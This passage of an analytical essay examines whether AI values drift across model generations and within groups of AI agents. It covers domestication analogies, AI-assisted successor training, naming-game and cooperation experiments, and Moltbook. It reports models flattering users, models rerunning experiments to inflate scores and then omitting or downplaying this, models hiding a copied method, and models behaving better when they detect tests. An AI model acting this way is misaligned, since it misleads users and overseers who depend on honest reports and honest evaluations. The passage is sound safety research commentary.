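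The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that meeting these three conditions doesn't determine what selection will favour, since dogs meet them too. In a passage quoted under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Boudry proposed that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated, and animals that escape and regain their autonomy are feral. By this standard AIs are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry thought current pressures mostly favour friendliness. Companies rush to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide, and some models have become so cautious that customers complain they are boring.

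The April episode fits Boudry and Friederich's account quite well, since OpenAI noticed a bad trait and removed it. But domestication guarantees only that animals fit what their breeders select for. Breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, OpenAI rewarded approval and got a model that flattered users.

The August episode is closer to what Hendrycks had in mind. People fought to keep GPT-4o because of its warmth, and this helped the trait spread whether or not it was good for them. Still, warmth is very different from the deception and power-seeking that Hendrycks feared. His argument is strongest where developers face competitive pressure, because a developer that removes a popular trait may lose customers to one that keeps it.

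Boudry's standard also shows what might end domestication. When Claude ranks the answers that will train a later Claude, it does some of the selecting that a breeder would do. Anthropic still decides how to use the rankings, so humans still control reproduction. But if people stopped checking the rankings, or could no longer judge them, they would have much less control than they seemed to.

### Testing one generation to predict the next

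Developers now do roughly what Hanson recommended in 2008. They release models in fairly small steps and test each one. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. An update that made GPT-4o flatter users was still released because the tests differed from ordinary use, as Yudkowsky had warned. But OpenAI noticed the mistake in two days and could reverse it, so Hanson's approach worked in the end.

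Yudkowsky worried about a mistake that nobody could reverse. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes passages in which he and Soares allow that an AI may act subservient "while it's young and dumb". They think that once it had power, it might invent a substitute for subservience, as people invented sucralose to replace sugar. Good behaviour in a long series of weak models would not rule this out, because none of them would have had the power to get the substitute.

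The published results show some progress from one generation to the next. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that o3 had been deceptive in 4.8% of answers in a sample representative of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

More recent evidence about honesty is less encouraging. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Their working showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

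Newer models from the same companies also misreported their work. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a published one without saying so. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although that change had contributed little to its score. One task can't establish how often each model does this, but it does show that the problem persisted from one version to the next at both companies.

Comparing generations is also getting harder because newer models are better at recognising tests. In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, more often than its predecessors did. The model generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test.

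Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, that figure falls to 0.5%. Testers would see a quarter as much misbehaviour, even though the successor would be just as dangerous in use.

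An AI's values at near-human ability are probably some evidence of its later values, as Hanson suggested, especially if developers study real conversations and the model's internal activity as well as test scores. But an AI's abilities affect how it behaves in a test, so developers can't assume that a steady improvement in scores will continue in much stronger systems.

### How far AIs design their successors

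Among the things today's AIs might do, building a successor comes closest to the guaranteed self-modification that Yudkowsky's freeze requires. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Clark wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that each version of Claude could then build the next one without human involvement.

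That has not happened yet, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, although the company is handing a growing share of the work to AI. Scientific American reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thought AI would most likely continue to speed up engineering while people kept control of the research.

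METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

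These numbers are uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An AI can do much of the work on its successor without being able to design one. To test this difference, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on graphics chips to find a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. In this method, a recent human invention, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing it.

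| Model | Did it know the human method? | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No | No real improvement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of the human method's gain |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably, from its training data | Tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, from its training data | The best score of the four, but below the paper's |

Sol's gain was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier techniques. The two newer models also struggled to carry out the right idea, which suggests that having it isn't enough. Owen and Bye concluded that AI is far from automating AI research, although they noted that recent models do much better than those of a year earlier.

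Other tests from 2026 gave similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* based the conclusion in its title on two case studies. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two leading models an average score of 65% on Epoch AI's own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research.

The developers' own warning thresholds are closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. FutureSearch noted that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated research as not reached. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude helps with developing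 leading language models because, it said in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), recent models can accelerate their own development. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a model could cross a threshold before anyone is sure that it has.

Even an AI that invented excellent training methods would not meet Yudkowsky's condition unless it could also predict how each method would affect its successor's values. People can't reliably predict this. OpenAI's staff chose every change in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and had nearly a year's experience with the model, but they did not foresee that the changes would make it flatter users. No AI has shown that it can do better, and today's models can't stop their developers from retraining or replacing them.

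So the condition for a freeze has not been met. In the meantime, giving AIs more of this work could well make drift worse, because each generation would evaluate the next using values it might have acquired by accident, and fewer people would be checking its evaluations.

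## Whether groups of AI agents develop shared norms of their own

An AI can also pick up habits from other AIs it works with, without any developer choosing to pass them on. People now run AI agents in groups, where one agent's output becomes another's input. If agents copy one another's habits, and some habits last longer than others, a group could develop its own culture. The AIs' values might then change between retrainings, as Hanson's forecast implies.

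Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that culture evolves under three conditions: variation, copying, and the spread of some variants more than others. Hendrycks applied the same conditions to AIs. A group that meets them might be evolving a word, a way of working or a goal. Only a change of goals would bear directly on the two forecasts about values.

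### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether copies of a language model would agree on a name for something. They repeatedly paired two of 24 copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its own last five games. It was prompted to collect as many points as possible, but not told that it belonged to a group.

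The groups settled on a single letter with all four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. In a two-letter version of the game, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99% of successes and switched to their partner's after 97% of failures. This behavior is enough for letters to spread and for one to become the group's shared choice.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when agents tested alone had no preference. Choosing between Q and M, a new Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third game the figure was 56.3%. The preference appeared only in agents with certain histories, so testing a new agent by itself could not have revealed it. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45%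 of the time.

A slight preference matters more in a larger group. Suppose each member independently chooses the letter M in its third game with probability 0.563, and the group adopts whichever letter most members choose. M will then win in about 73% of groups of 24, 98% of groups of 240, and 99.997% of groups of 1,000. Real agents influence one another, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) explains that Flint and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations based on four models' choices. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

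Anagnou and Salge call a shared habit a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one, as countries have with which side of the road to drive on. By this standard, the habit that a large enough group of copies of one model reaches in the naming game is a training bias brought out by interaction, not a norm. This is a problem for the idea of AI cultures competing with one another, because selection can't favor one group's habits over another's if every large group of copies ends up with the same ones. Groups built on different models would still differ, so most of the variety would come from the developers.

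Ashery and colleagues also tested how many stubborn agents it took to overturn a convention. These agents always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a minority of 21% to 25% was enough to convert the rest. The models needed between 2% and 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group favoured. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter without any stubborn agents.

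The naming game is a well-known experiment, so the models' training data probably describes it. Barrie and Törnberg argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the results would look the same if the models were just recalling how the game ends. Ashery and colleagues answered in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the biases differed from model to model and were hard to explain by memory alone.

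A later repeat partly supports both sides. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve open-weight models, and ten of them formed conventions. In five, all of the first twenty pairs matched on the first name in the list, which looked like recall, but every agent had been reading the list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these models needed 75 to 129 games to agree instead of 50. So the agents did negotiate, but they started with a strong shared preference. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the leading models may behave differently.

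### Strategies that spread

Agents can change the names they use without giving anything up. Vallinder and Hughes studied something more important, whether agents would learn to be generous. Twelve copies of a model started with 10 units each. In each round, an agent could give some of its units to a partner, who received twice as many, and later partners could see how generous it had been. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each model, with ten generations in each run.

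Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous in three of the five runs. GPT-4o groups became slightly less generous in all five, and several Gemini 1.5 Flash groups improved and then collapsed. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have determined the outcome.

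These results are early, and newer models rank differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and those that scored well spread through a simulated population of twelve players. When all three kinds began in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although the company's GPT-4o had done worst in the earlier study. When two thirds of the players began as aggressive and moves sometimes went wrong, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, roughly the two thirds expected by chance.

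Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three recent models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Users who did badly tended to copy users who did better. In one of the games, each agent can keep a unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone. If c of the n agents contribute, each agent receives

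2c/n, plus 1 if it kept its own unit.

Everyone ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 2/n, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the larger groups, users stopped asking the models to be generous and selfish instructions became dominant, so most of the possible benefit was lost. The models would still have been as generous as before if asked.

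### Selection or biased copying

Vallinder and Hughes could not be sure that selection had made Claude's groups more generous. New agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so generosity might have risen even if the surviving half had been chosen at random.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the missing comparison. They gave arithmetic problems to twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a program replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt. Nobody told the agents how they earned money. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

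| What the market charged for | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Length of answers | 37% | 10% |
| Nothing; agents removed at random | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the last row could be due to chance, but it is half as large as the rise in the first. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from Claude's tendency to reword prompts to ask for more careful work. The collapse in the second market must have come from selection, because it went in the opposite direction. That market charged for length, and agents that wrote less working made more mistakes, even though the market never rewarded wrong answers. By the end, prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from the same founder.

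Biased copying can also change a culture without any selection. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models pass texts along chains of 50 steps, with instructions to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They scored every text for properties such as toxicity and length, then fitted a line:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is 0, all texts finish with the same score wherever they began. If s is 1 and I is 0, they finish where they started. If s is between 0 and 1, texts move towards a resting point, I/(1 − s), where the initial and final scores are equal. For example, if I is 0.09 and s is 0.1, texts that start at 0 and 0.8 finish at 0.09 and 0.17, close to the resting point of 0.1.

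The pull was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Hanson expects human culture to drift randomly, but these copying errors push consistently in one direction and then level off, which might limit how far a culture of AIs could drift. But Perez and colleagues tested older models, and measured qualities of texts rather than what the models would choose.

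The experiments meet the three conditions in different ways. People or programs often do things that the agents would have to do themselves in a culture of their own.

| Experiment | What varied | Who copied it | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Names | The agents | Names that produced matches |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | New agents | Strategies of the richer half |
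| Zúñiga Bolívar | Aggressive or cooperative attitudes | A simulation | Attitudes that scored well |
| Willis and colleagues | Models and instructions | Simulated users | Choices that earned more |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A program, using Claude to reword them | Prompts of profitable agents |
| Perez and colleagues | Texts | The next model in the chain | Everything; there was no selection |

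### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. The site claimed 1.5 million agents within days, but security researchers found that people ran them from about 17,000 accounts. The agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and announced that humanity was obsolete. A culture of AIs seemed to have appeared outside the laboratory, and screenshots spread around the world.

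In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw, the software behind most of them, wakes an agent every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells it to post breaks the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

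Irregular posting could have other causes, such as unreliable hardware. But when owners had to reconnect their agents after a 44-hour shutdown of the site, the irregular posters returned first, as you would expect if people were watching them closely. Even an agent that posted on schedule was not independent, because its owner had usually written a file describing its character. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files determined what an agent believed, how it wrote and which topics it discussed.

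Researchers disagree about how much real social life was left among the agents. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that communities converged on their own norms and agents enforced them. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents rarely argued or returned one another's attention, and that votes carried little information. Strict changes to the site's instructions altered the agents' behaviour overnight but not their flattering tone or similar vocabulary, which suggests that the tone and vocabulary came from the models.

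Agents can behave alike because they share instructions or training, without influencing one another. To check for influence, Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying a group's records with the agents' reactions to one another removed and seeing whether the shared habit survives. If the agents' praise and criticism had been sustaining the habit, it should fade.

Moltbook's later history suggests that agents have trouble producing enough variety on their own. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months. Over the weeks, individual agents repeated themselves more, and different agents became slightly more alike. Some agents stayed original. In interviews and surveys, their owners said they cared about novelty, supplied unusual material from their own lives and changed that material when the agent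 grew repetitive. This is a correlation among agents chosen for their originality, so it doesn't prove that the owners' efforts kept them original. If those efforts did, people were still providing much of the variety that a culture needs to evolve.

### Conventions and terminal values

A convention can change without changing anyone's terminal values. A driver who moves from London to Paris starts driving on the right without caring any less about safety. The same was true in the naming game. An agent that valued the letter Q for its own sake would give up points to keep using it, but the agents almost always dropped a letter after one failure.

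The experiments on cooperation have a similar limit. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible, so generosity was a way to build a reputation and get more units back. Anagnou and Salge argue that experimenters across the field usually supply the goals as well as the rules, so their results cannot show what agents would care about if left to themselves.

Models seem to bring some concerns of their own from training. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of six models agreed with their colleagues more often when they had social reasons to, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents in a prompt that they would die if their energy ran out. Many abandoned tasks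 that meant crossing a deadly area, and some of the strongest models attacked other agents when food was scarce. These tendencies could give a group something to reward or punish, but the group did not create them.

Researchers have observed agents changing their words, strategies and instructions, but have not shown a group of agents changing its members' terminal values. To test for this, they could let agents interact under a norm, then move them to a group where following it loses them points and no other agent reacts to whether they do. If the agents kept following the norm, they might have come to value it. They might also be repeating their own earlier behaviour, as single agents do on long tasks, so the researchers would have to clear the agents' records and test them again.

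In the laboratory experiments, that last step would probably remove everything the agents had learned, because none of the models' weights changed. A convention could last longer if a developer trained a new model on the agents' conversations. The new model might then follow the convention in situations where it no longer served any purpose, which is closer to having a value.

### Whether institutions could stop serving people

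Changes in convention could do great harm even if no AI's values changed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI. For example, a government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has reasons to keep them healthy and fairly content, but those reasons would weaken if AIs did most of the work. People could also lose influence over culture if AIs wrote most books and articles and chose which ones to promote.

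Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films. Without being asked to, they preferred the AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. An institution that let such models make its choices would gradually favour AI-written work and the people who used it. The simulated users who stopped being generous and the market that produced useless calculators also show how a system can get worse while everyone in it responds sensibly to local incentives.

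These are small, artificial cases, and the larger argument depends on the process continuing for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That isn't obvious, since advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and enforceable contracts, and institutions that decayed badly enough might slow AI down too.

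It is also unclear why people wouldn't notice and change course. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still prevent the outcome, but they think it would take new research, regulation and international coordination. When four accounts were producing 32% of all comments on Moltbook, the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But people ran both organisations and could see what had gone wrong, so these quick corrections are weak evidence about an institution where AIs also do most of the monitoring and where replacing them would mean giving up most of the workforce.
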